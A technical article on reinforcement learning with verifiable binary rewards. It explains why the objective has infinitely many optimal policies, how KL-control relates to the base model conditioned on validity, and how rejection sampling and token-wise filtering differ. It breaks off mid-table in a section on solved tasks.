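# Binary rewards, the KL penalty and the filtered base model

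## Language models, verifiers and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use it for mathematics, programming and formal proof. The model writes an answer, the program scores it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make answers that score 1 more likely. This reward does not distinguish between correct answers. A model that always repeats one correct proof and a model that produces a hundred different correct proofs both score 1 every time, so the reward alone does not determine which of them training should aim for.

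Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this training, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible model under the combined objective approaches the original model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its right answers scaled up to sum to one. In practice, training often produces a different model, one that has lost much of its variety.

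### Outputs, verifiers and validity

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it, and carries on until it draws a marker that ends the output. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole output y = (y₁, …, y_T):

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

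A model that works token by token also defines a probability distribution over complete outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the model this way, which is convenient here because the verifier marks only finished outputs. With the prompt held fixed, we can write the probability of an output y as π(y). In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the entire output. The base model, written a, is the model before this training begins. Its token probabilities come from exponentials of scores and are therefore never exactly zero, so the base model has full support, meaning that it gives every possible output a probability above zero.

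A verifier is a program v that maps an output to 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two typical examples. In the first, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the result in a box, and a short script extracts the boxed number and compares it with 77. In the second, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the function on a few inputs and returns 1 only if every test passes. (Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests, so their rewards are not binary.) A third kind of verifier is Lean, a proof assistant. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks every step. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, ran their experiments with Lean.

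The valid set contains all outputs that the verifier accepts for a given prompt, and it is usually large even when the question has one answer. For the primes question, any working that ends in a boxed 77 passes, including bad working that gets there by luck. For the coding question, a recursive Fibonacci function passes, and so does one with a loop. Lambert, who belonged to the group that coined the term RLVR, recalls that the group first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards. That name would have suited the primes question but not the coding one, where a test can accept many different solutions and no reference answer is needed.

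Someone who only wants to read "77" may not care which valid outputs a model produces. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the single best output, but they add that a full distribution also measures the model's uncertainty, and that some methods improve accuracy by sampling many answers and comparing them. The case for variety is stronger in theorem proving. A hard theorem may require an unusual derivation, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out, so a prover that makes hundreds of attempts gains little if they are all alike.

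The validity rate μ of a policy is the probability that one sample from it is valid. Since the reward is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, μ is also the policy's expected reward. The base validity rate, A₁, is the same quantity for the base model, and a fully valid policy has μ exactly equal to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the theory on a case small enough to work by hand, with only five possible outputs:

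| Output | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model a(y) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Verifier v(y) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here A₁ = 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.50, so the base model produces a valid output half the time. Each of the two invalid outputs is more probable than any valid one. Among the valid outputs, y₂ is more than twice as probable as y₁.

### From marks to gradients

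Training has to turn marks of 0 and 1 into changes to the model's parameters, θ. A verifier has no useful derivative (a proof checks or it doesn't), so the optimiser cannot ask how to make an output slightly more valid. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, differentiates the probabilities of the outputs instead. Because ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient of the expected reward becomes an average over the policy's own samples:

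∇ E[v(y)] = Σ v(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) v(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[v(y) ∇ log π(y)]

The policy gradient is the average, over sampled outputs, of the direction in parameter space that makes each output more likely, multiplied by that output's reward. With a binary reward, following this gradient amounts to discarding the invalid samples and making the valid ones more likely.

Most implementations also subtract a baseline b from the reward to make the gradient estimate less noisy. This doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities sum to 1 and ∇ log π therefore averages to zero over the policy's samples. If b is the validity rate μ, a valid sample has weight 1 − μ and an invalid one has weight −μ. In the five-output case, suppose the model has one adjustable score per output and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. The gradient of the validity rate with respect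 to the score of y is then π(y)(v(y) − μ). At the base model, this is 0.05, 0.11 and 0.09 for the three valid outputs and −0.125 for each invalid one.

Two descendants of REINFORCE, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), dominate practice. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which takes several steps on the same batch of samples. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities near 1, which removes the incentive for a large change in one update. GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping but drops the second network that PPO uses to estimate the baseline. Instead, it samples a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

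For example, if two outputs in a group of eight are valid, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each valid output gets a weight of about +1.73 and each invalid one about −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

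Clipping in PPO and GRPO compares the policy with a recent version of itself, not with the base model. It limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. Keeping the policy close to the base model requires a separate penalty, which needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

### KL divergence and total variation

For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the KL divergence is

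KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

with natural logarithms throughout. It is the average, over samples from P, of the log of how much more probable P makes the sample than Q does. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Two conventions settle what happens at probability zero. Where P(y) = 0, the term counts as 0, whatever Q(y) is; this fits the fact that t log t shrinks to 0 as t does. Where P(y) is positive and Q(y) = 0, the term is infinite, and so is the whole sum. A single output that P can produce and Q cannot is enough.

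The order of the arguments matters. Let P be a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5), and Q a biased one, (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37

If the biased coin is more extreme, (0.99, 0.01), the values move apart, to about 1.61 for KL(P ‖ Q) and 0.64 for KL(Q ‖ P). If it never lands tails, (1, 0), KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite, because P still produces tails and Q does not. KL(Q ‖ P) is only log 2, about 0.69, because the tails term is multiplied by zero.

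When a policy is meant to imitate a target distribution, KL(target ‖ policy) is called forward KL and KL(policy ‖ target) is called reverse KL. Forward KL averages over what the target produces, so it grows large when the policy misses some of it. Reverse KL averages over what the policy produces, so it grows large when the policy produces things that the target rarely or never does, and it penalizes omissions comparatively little. If the target is a fair coin, a policy that always produces heads has an infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of 0.69. Kruszewski and colleagues use the common labels "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, a mode being a region where a distribution puts much of its probability.

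The penalty in language-model training has the policy in the first place and the base model in the second. KL-control is the name for maximising

E[v(y)] − β KL(π ‖ a)

where the expectation runs over outputs of the policy π and the KL weight β sets how much reward a given departure from the base model must earn. No term of the penalty can be infinite, since a gives every output some probability. Nobody can sum over all possible outputs of a real model, but nobody has to: KL(π ‖ a) is an average over the policy's own samples, so the trainer can subtract β log(π(y)/a(y)) from the reward of each sampled output and then use a policy gradient as before. With β = 0.1, a valid output that the base model produces with probability 0.10 and the policy with probability 0.40 earns 1 − 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.86. The adjusted reward depends on the parameters, which in general would add a second term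 to the gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that here the extra term averages to zero.

Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty as training runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit than those learned from human preferences. Removing it sets β = 0, so the base model no longer appears in the objective.

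Another measure of distance, the total variation distance between P and Q, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outputs. Unlike the KL divergence, it always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the order of P and Q. For the fair coin and the (0.9, 0.1) coin it is 0.4. In the five-output case, a policy that gives every output probability 0.2 is at a distance of 0.12 from the base model. Its validity rate is 0.6 and the base model's is 0.5. This difference could not have exceeded 0.12, because the total variation distance limits the difference in probability for every set of outputs, including the valid ones.

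### Where the question comes from

The KL penalty is older than its use on language models. In 2005 Kappen, in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, showed that for a certain class of noisy control problems the normally non-linear equation for the best control becomes linear, so random simulation can solve it. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007), let the controller set a system's transition probabilities directly and penalized it by the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. Replacing the uncontrolled system with the base model gives essentially the penalty above. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, followed earlier work by Jaques and colleagues in using this penalty to keep a model's text coherent, and to keep the model within the range where a reward learned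 from human judgements could still be trusted. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, first defined the distribution they wanted, the one closest to the base model among all those that satisfy a constraint, and then trained a policy to match it. In 2022 Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues connected the two approaches by proving that KL-control also matches a policy to a reweighted base model, in reverse KL. In December 2025 Kruszewski and colleagues used a verifier as the constraint and trained theorem provers towards the resulting distribution. In May 2026 Dymetman, a co-author of all three matching papers, combined these ideas for binary rewards, working out in what sense KL-control selects the base model conditioned on validity, and why a policy trained by reverse KL may still end up far from it.

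## Why a binary reward has infinitely many optimal policies

With β = 0, the objective is just the expected reward, Σ π(y) v(y), which is the validity rate μ. To find the policies that maximise it, we ignore the model's parameters for now and let π be any probability distribution over outputs.

### The flat top of the simplex

A distribution over n outputs is a list of n non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the set of all such lists is the probability simplex. For three outputs the simplex is a triangle. Each corner is a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on one output, and every other point is a mixture of the corners. For the five outputs in Dymetman's example, the simplex has five corners and four dimensions.

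Expected reward is linear in π, so the expected reward of a mixture of two policies is the same mixture of their expected rewards. If one policy scores 0.4 and another 0.8, an even mixture scores 0.6. For three outputs, we can picture the expected reward as height above the triangle. Linearity makes this surface a flat, tilted sheet, so its highest part is either a corner or a whole edge. If only y₁ is valid, the highest part is the corner at y₁. If y₁ and y₂ are both valid, every point on the edge between them has height 1. Corners, edges and their counterparts in higher dimensions are called faces.

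The same holds for any number of outputs and any reward r that has a highest value M. For every policy,

M − Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) (M − r(y))

No term on the right is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when π(y) = 0 for every output whose reward is below M. The optimal policies are therefore those that produce only top-scoring outputs. With a binary reward and at least one valid output, M is 1 and the optimal policies are those that produce only valid outputs. If there are at least two valid outputs, there are infinitely many optimal policies, because a policy that produces one valid output with probability t and another with probability 1 − t is optimal for every t between 0 and 1. With m valid outputs, the optimal policies form a face of the probability simplex with m corners and m − 1 dimensions.

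In the five-output example the face is a triangle with corners at y₁, y₂ and y₃. Three of its members are:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ | Expected reward | Chance that two samples differ | Validity left if the likeliest output fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform on valid outputs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
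| Rescaled base model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The rescaled base model is an optimal policy that divides each valid output's base probability by the base validity rate, 0.50. The reward doesn't favor it over the other optimal policies, but the next section explains what makes it special.

The last two columns show differences that a user might care about but that the expected reward doesn't measure. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures variety as the probability that two correct answers are different solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that if a change in conditions makes some valid outputs invalid, the uniform policy keeps the most probability on valid outputs in the worst case.

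The size of the optimal face depends on what we count as an output. One of d'Aliberti and colleagues' problems asks for a graph colouring and has six valid answers, so the face has six corners if the outputs are colourings. It has far more if the outputs are complete texts, because the model can reach the same colouring through different working. For the same reason, the primes question has infinitely many optimal policies even though its only right answer is 77.

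Every distribution over correct outputs reaches the same maximum expected reward, as the proof of a proposition in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows. The proof then picks one corner of the simplex, where a single correct output has probability 1, and the proposition presents that corner as the optimal policy. A linear function on a simplex with finitely many corners always has a maximum at some corner, but it can also have maxima elsewhere.

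### One best output, no best output, or many

A reward that isn't binary can have a single optimal policy. Suppose a valid output earns a reward of 1 minus 0.001 per token, with a floor of zero, and one valid output is shorter than all the others and short enough to earn a positive reward. The only optimal policy then assigns all its probability to that output, so its samples have no variety.

A reward can also have no optimal policy. Suppose valid outputs can be arbitrarily long, and a valid output of T tokens gets a reward of 1 − 1/T. Then for every output, there is a longer one with a higher reward. The expected reward can get arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy reaches 1. This can only happen with infinitely many outputs, so a limit on length rules it out.

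Dymetman places ties between these two cases and calls binary rewards the cleanest instance of a tie. When a reward takes a continuous range of values, as a score learned from human judgements does, an exact tie for first place is usually a coincidence, and a slight change in the scores would break it. A binary reward has only two values, so if any output is valid, the maximum exists and all valid outputs share it. Giving programs partial credit for passing some of the tests doesn't remove the tie, because all programs that pass every test still receive the highest reward.

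### Changing the objective

Developers often maximise something other than the plain validity rate. For a single prompt, the common alternatives are still increasing functions of μ, including some that sound as if they should favour variety.

A baseline does not change the average gradient, so it cannot break the tie. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) describes a common version, in which each sample's baseline is the mean reward of the others. d'Aliberti and colleagues calculate that including the sample itself in the mean multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G samples, so its direction stays the same.

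GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that, with large groups and without clipping or a KL penalty, its average update follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √μ. They find a logarithm behind rejection sampling, in which the trainer draws outputs until it has a set number of valid ones and then makes those more likely. On average this follows the gradient of log μ, because

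∇ log μ = ∇μ / μ = E[∇ log π(y) | y is valid]

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, approximate this gradient with a fixed number of samples, N. They divide the sum of the valid samples' gradients by the number of valid samples, where REINFORCE would divide by N. Their analysis connects the logarithm to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is valid, which is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Expanding the logarithm gives

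log μ = −Σ (1 − μ)^k / k, and so ∇ log μ = Σ (1/k) ∇ pass@k

with both sums running over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With N samples, their estimator is correct on average for the first N terms. A single term gives back the ordinary expected reward.

By the chain rule, the gradient of any function F(μ) is F′(μ) ∇μ, so for one prompt these objectives all push the parameters in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push:

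| Objective | F(μ) | Weight F′(μ) | Weight at μ = 0.01 | At μ = 0.5 | At μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | μ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO (idealised) | 2 arcsin √μ | 1/√(μ(1 − μ)) | 10.1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Log validity | log μ | 1/μ | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
| pass@8 | 1 − (1 − μ)⁸ | 8(1 − μ)⁷ | 7.5 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |

Each F is strictly increasing, so it is largest exactly when μ = 1. The optimal policies for the prompt are therefore again all the fully valid ones.

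Maximizing log μ, the log-likelihood of the event "the output is valid", does not single out one distribution over valid outputs, even though it is called maximum likelihood. The objective adds up the probabilities of all valid outputs before taking the logarithm, so moving probability from one valid output to another leaves it unchanged. In supervised training on a set of written solutions, by contrast, maximum likelihood has a definite target, the distribution of solutions in the data. Davis and Recht make the related point that the log objective has no natural reading as maximum likelihood unless the prompt has only one correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues do assume one correct final answer, up to equivalence, but many chains of reasoning can lead to it, and their objective does not favor any of these over the others.

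For a single prompt, pass@k depends only on μ, which is more surprising because researchers often use pass@k to track diversity. A policy that always repeats one correct proof has a pass@k of 1 for every k. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, notes that the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction on each prompt, and concludes that pass@k is useful as a diagnostic but not as an objective. In the experiments of *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training on pass@k raised pass@1, which is consistent with the shared gradient direction.

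Accepting less than perfect validity doesn't make the optimal policy unique either. Thrampoulidis and colleagues add to GRPO's objective an entropy term that is largest when valid and invalid outputs are equally likely. When the term's weight exceeds roughly 1.5, the optimal validity rate falls below 1. Every policy with that lower rate is then optimal, and there are still infinitely many of them, because a policy can divide its probability among the valid outputs in any proportions, and likewise among the invalid ones.

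To break the tie, the objective needs a term that depends on how a policy divides its probability among the valid outputs. One option is to add the policy's entropy over all outputs, weighted by τ. At any positive τ, the optimum gives each output a probability proportional to exp(v(y)/τ), so an invalid output keeps e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a valid one. With τ = 0.2 in the five-output example, this leaves about 0.4 per cent of the probability on invalid outputs. The optimum becomes uniform on the valid outputs only in the limit as τ goes to zero, although Lochab and colleagues state that this uniform distribution is the unique optimum for every sufficiently small positive τ. A KL penalty breaks the tie similarly, but in favour of the rescaled base model.

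### When prompts compete

The weights in the table matter when one model has to handle many prompts. Davis and Recht point out that the choice of F makes no difference at the global optimum if the model is expressive enough to be fully valid on every prompt. Otherwise, different objectives can have different optima.

Suppose a model can only choose how often to use each of two strategies, and must use the same mix on two prompts. Strategy A solves the first prompt 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Strategy B solves them 50 and 30 per cent of the time. Always using A gives the best average validity rate, 0.45 against 0.40 for B. Always using B gives the best average log validity, since always using A would leave the second prompt with a validity rate of zero. Always using B also gives the best average pass@8, about 0.97 against 0.50 for A.

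*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) studies a general version of this set-up and proves that, once strategies specialise, every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. Reweighting can still bring gains. Tajwar and colleagues used their method to train two Qwen3 language models on mathematics problems, and in seven of eight test settings pass@k was higher than for both the base model and a GRPO-trained model. Better coverage of hard prompts can produce such a gain even though the objective ranks all fully valid policies for any one prompt equally.

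### Approaching the face

So far π could be any distribution. But a language model has full support, so its μ stays below 1 and, strictly speaking, it falls under the earlier case with no best policy. If its scores can grow without bound, it can get arbitrarily close to any point on the face but cannot reach it.

No such model puts all its probability on valid outputs, so the reward does distinguish between policies near the face, but not by their variety. In the five-output model, adding 10 to the base model's scores for all three valid outputs brings the policy very close to the rescaled base model, with about 45 invalid samples per million. Adding 10 to the score of y₁ alone brings the policy close to the point mass on y₁, with about 227 invalid samples per million, and adding 12 instead reduces that to about 31. The nearly collapsed policy therefore gets a lower expected reward than the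 varied one when 10 is added to y₁ and a higher one when 12 is added, depending only on how far the score of y₁ has moved.

The objective thus has no unique target, and it does not determine where a particular training run will end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse of trained policies onto a few outcomes to the expected-reward objective itself. But their derivation follows gradient ascent on softmax scores, a procedure that gives larger updates to outputs that are already more probable. The binary reward gives a collapsed policy no advantage over any other fully valid one, as d'Aliberti and colleagues note.

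## The base model conditioned on validity

The rescaled base model from the five-output example has a general definition. Whenever the base validity rate A₁ is above zero, the filtered distribution is

p*(y) = a(y)/A₁ if y is valid, and p*(y) = 0 if it is not.

This is the probability that the base model produces y, given that it produces something valid. The ratios between the probabilities of valid outputs don't change. No valid output becomes less probable, because A₁ is at most 1.

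Removing outputs doesn't always reduce variety. Suppose a base model gives probability 0.9 to one wrong output and 0.05 to each of two right ones. Two samples from the base model differ less than a fifth of the time. p* gives each right output probability 0.5, so two of its samples differ half the time.

### The closest fully valid policy

Let q be any fully valid policy. On valid outputs a(y) = A₁ p*(y), and q has no probability anywhere else, so

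KL(q ‖ a) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / a(y))

= Σ q(y) log(q(y) / (A₁ p*(y)))

= KL(q ‖ p*) + log(1/A₁)

The last step uses only that q sums to 1. The term log(1/A₁) is the same for every fully valid policy, and KL(q ‖ p*) is zero only when q is p*. So p* is the unique fully valid policy closest to the base model. Information theorists call this policy an I-projection, after work by Csiszár in 1975.

The policy q must be the first argument of the KL divergence, as it is in the usual KL penalty. The reverse divergence, KL(a ‖ q), is infinite for every fully valid q, because the base model a produces invalid outputs and q does not, so it cannot be used to rank these policies.

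In the five-output example, the identity splits the cost of each policy into a part that perfect validity requires and a part that comes from rearranging the valid outputs:

| Fully valid policy | KL from the base model | Excess over p* |
|---|---|---|
| p* = (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |
| Uniform on valid outputs | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Point mass on y₂ | 1.51 | 0.82 |
| Point mass on y₁ | log 10 ≈ 2.30 | 1.61 |

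The uniform policy is almost as close to the base model as p* is, because this base model happens to give its valid outputs fairly similar probabilities. The required part of the KL divergence grows slowly as prompts get harder, from 0.69 when the base model succeeds half the time to 6.9 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The next section proves that KL-control converges to p* only as the penalty coefficient approaches zero.

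### Sampling by rejection

Anyone with the base model and the verifier can sample from p* exactly, without training anything: draw outputs from the base model until one is valid, and keep that one. The chance that the procedure returns a particular valid y is

a(y) · (1 + (1 − A₁) + (1 − A₁)² + …) = a(y)/A₁

where each power of 1 − A₁ is the chance that all earlier draws failed. The number of draws averages 1/A₁. That is two in the five-output example, and a thousand for a prompt that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts. With a fixed budget the procedure can also come back empty-handed. At A₁ = 0.01, a hundred draws all fail about 37 per cent of the time.

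The same draws also give an estimate of A₁, but only a rough one for hard prompts. If A₁ is 0.01, a thousand draws yield about ten valid outputs, give or take three.

One reason to train a policy to imitate p* instead of sampling from it by rejection is to save compute. Another is that rejection needs the verifier every time someone uses the model. Someone with a new question can still run Lean, but they have no script like the one for the primes question, which works only because its author already knows that the answer is 77.

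### Why filtering token by token gives something else

Filtering during generation avoids wasted draws. At each step, the sampler removes the tokens that would make a valid output impossible and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Developers do this to make models write well-formed code or database queries. Every finished output is valid, but the distribution is in general not p*.

The exact rule needs one more quantity. Let c(s) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the text s, ends with a valid output. Then the probability that p* gives to the next token t is

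p*(t | s) = a(t | s) · c(st) / c(s)

where st is the text with t added. In words, it is the base probability, times the chance of a valid completion after the token, divided by the same chance before it. Multiplying these factors along a whole valid output, each c cancels against the next, except for the last, which is 1 because the output is finished and valid, and the first, which is c of the empty text, or A₁. What remains is a(y)/A₁.

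Filtering token by token depends only on whether c(st) is above zero. Suppose the first token is A or B with probability 0.5 each, and one more token completes the output. The base model finishes validly with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, so A₁ is 0.5.

| | Base model | Chance of a valid completion | p* | Token-wise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
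| First token B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| KL from the base model | 0 | | 0.69 | 1.20 |

Both filters produce only valid outputs. The token-wise filter leaves the first choice unchanged, since both A and B can still lead to a valid output. Half the time it therefore enters a branch where the base model would usually have failed, and it forces a valid ending there. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.51 higher than that of p*, and by the identity above, this difference equals its KL divergence from p*.

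The gap can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the base model produces all 32 five-digit strings equally often, p* gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. The token-wise filter gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of the strings start with 0 and the filter then forces every remaining digit to be 0.

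For the primes question, the token-wise filter would be almost useless. The model could still end with a boxed 77 after any working, however bad, so the filter would allow all working and intervene only in the box, to force the right number. Whole-output filtering changes the working from the first token, favouring openings that tend to lead to 77.

Nobody can compute c(s) exactly for a real model, because it sums over all possible continuations. For grammars, Özgü and colleagues found an approximation that needs little compute. They drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, labelled each by whether it parsed, and trained a small model to predict that label from the parser state and the candidate token. Multiplying the filtered token probabilities by this prediction cut the KL divergence from the exact target by a factor of four to five on average, and generation took at most 1.25 times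 as long as with the plain filter. A script that reads a boxed number has no equivalent of the parser state to summarize a half-written argument.

### The base model's preferences

So p* is well defined and, given enough draws, easy to sample. But being closest to the base model is desirable only to the extent that the relative probabilities the base model assigns to valid outputs are worth keeping.

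GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimum of KL-control, p*, is often not diverse. They count a target as diverse only if all its high-reward outputs have high probability. When two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under p* as under the base model, whatever the KL weight β. If the base model produces one correct answer 99 times as often as another, so does p*, and lowering β does not change that ratio. So p* fails their test whenever the base model strongly favors some high-reward outputs over others.

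In their language model experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded any correctly formatted 1 or 2. Across a range of KL weights and random seeds, in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

The argument is correct, and the task is a fair example of a target that misses what the user wanted. The verifier marks one output at a time, so its reward can't measure whether the choices are evenly spread, and p* repeats the base model's bias. But the collapse is weaker evidence against p* than it looks. The base model produces more 1s than 2s, and the optimum keeps that ratio at every β. The runs that settled on 2 therefore favored the number that is less common in the optimum. A run that settled on 1 also went further towards 1 than the optimum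 does, unless the base model almost never said 2. GX-Chen and colleagues describe lost diversity as a natural consequence of solving the problem correctly, which holds for very lopsided base models, but in these runs training also seems to have failed to solve the problem.

Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward. The anchor is the valid output in each batch that is most probable under the base model, and every other valid output gets a bonus of β times the log of how many times less probable it is than the anchor. With β = 0.1, a valid output a hundred times less probable than the anchor gets a reward of about 1.46 instead of 1. The bonus exactly cancels the base model's preference among valid outputs, so the optimum gives them all the same probability. On the same task, many of the runs with this change produced 1s and 2s about equally often, and correctness did not decline.

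Equal probability is clearly desirable when there are two answers, but not across all valid texts. A valid Python function stays valid if a comment full of random characters follows it, and the number of possible comments multiplies with every added token. Under any realistic length limit, nearly all valid programs therefore end in long stretches of junk, and a uniform distribution over valid texts would produce junk nearly every time. p* stays readable because it keeps the base model's relative probabilities. A real training run would not reach the uniform distribution, since the bonus applies only to outputs that the policy samples. A narrower and better complaint is that p* should perhaps balance distinct answers or methods, while keeping the base model's relative probabilities for different ways of writing each one.

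*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises the KL penalty for making a policy copy the base model's full distribution, which conflicts with the sharpening that correctness requires. It proposes keeping the policy within a safe set of outputs without prescribing their proportions. The conflict exists at a positive β, because the penalty also keeps some probability on the base model's wrong answers. It disappears at p*, where every output is valid and the policy keeps only the base model's proportions among valid outputs. Keeping those proportions is still a choice, and covering the same outputs in other proportions would be a legitimate alternative.

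### What the verifier wrongly accepts

A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts lucky guesses, and a weak set of tests accepts broken programs. Filtering keeps these along with the real solutions. Suppose 2 per cent of the base model's outputs are correct, another 1 per cent are wrong but accepted, and the verifier rejects the rest. Then A₁ is 0.03, and both kinds of accepted output are about 33 times as likely under p* as under the base model. Two thirds of p*'s outputs are correct, up from 2 per cent, but the other third are wrong and the verifier accepts them all.

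There is a limit to how bad this can get. Let h(y) be any measure of harm that is never negative, such as 1 for a wrongly accepted output and 0 otherwise. Its average under p* is

Σ p*(y) h(y) = (1/A₁) Σ a(y) h(y), summed over valid y, ≤ (1/A₁) E_a[h]

where E_a[h] is the average under the base model. Leaving out the invalid outputs can only lower the sum, so filtering raises expected harm by at most a factor of 1/A₁. In the example the wrongly accepted share rises from 1 to 33 per cent, which is exactly that factor, because all of this harm sits on accepted outputs.

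No other fully valid policy has as strong a guarantee as p*. The probabilities of the valid outputs must sum to 1, so a policy that gives one valid output less probability than p* does must give another more. That other output is then more than 1/A₁ times as probable as under the base model, and it may be a harmful one. Suppose the base model writes a wrongly accepted output once in a million attempts. With A₁ = 0.03, p* writes it about once in 30,000 attempts, whereas a policy that has collapsed onto it writes it every time and gets a perfect reward.

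For the same reason, the reward bonus for rare outputs also has a drawback. It is largest for the accepted texts to which the base model assigns the lowest probability, and the verifier will have accepted some of those by mistake.

The guarantee weakens as prompts get harder. If the base model properly solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts but correctly guesses its three-digit answer once in 1,000, about 99 per cent of p* consists of guesses. The fault still lies more with the verifier than with p*, since every policy that maximises the reward depends on the same verifier, and most of them offer less protection than p*. But the fault is serious on hard problems with short answers, and staying close to the base model does not fix it.

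### What the base model almost never writes

The filtered distribution p* gives every valid output some probability, because the base model does, but some of these probabilities are so small that nobody will ever see the output in practice. If A₁ is 0.5 and the base model writes a particular valid proof once in a billion attempts, p* produces it once in 500 million.

Even if the base model almost never solves a prompt, with A₁ at one in a billion, p* is still fully valid, and a model that matched it would solve the problem every time. But p* is hard to reach, because getting one sample from it would take a billion draws from the base model on average, and every reward in a training run would be zero.

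In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured how often training with verifiable rewards finds solutions that were out of the base model's reach. They compared each trained model with its base model question by question, and counted a question as within a model's reach if at least one of many samples passed, up to 8,192 per question in mathematics. One of their main subjects was ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for unusually long with GRPO and a KL penalty. Its second version solved 48 questions that its base model had not, and failed 175 that its base model had solved. Both solved 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793. Losses outnumbered gains in the totals for every trained model, though both numbers were small for the larger models, which had 7 and 14 billion parameters.

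Individual tasks looked very different from each other. These are the percentages solved with one attempt and with many:

| Task | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Attempts allowed | Base | ProRL |
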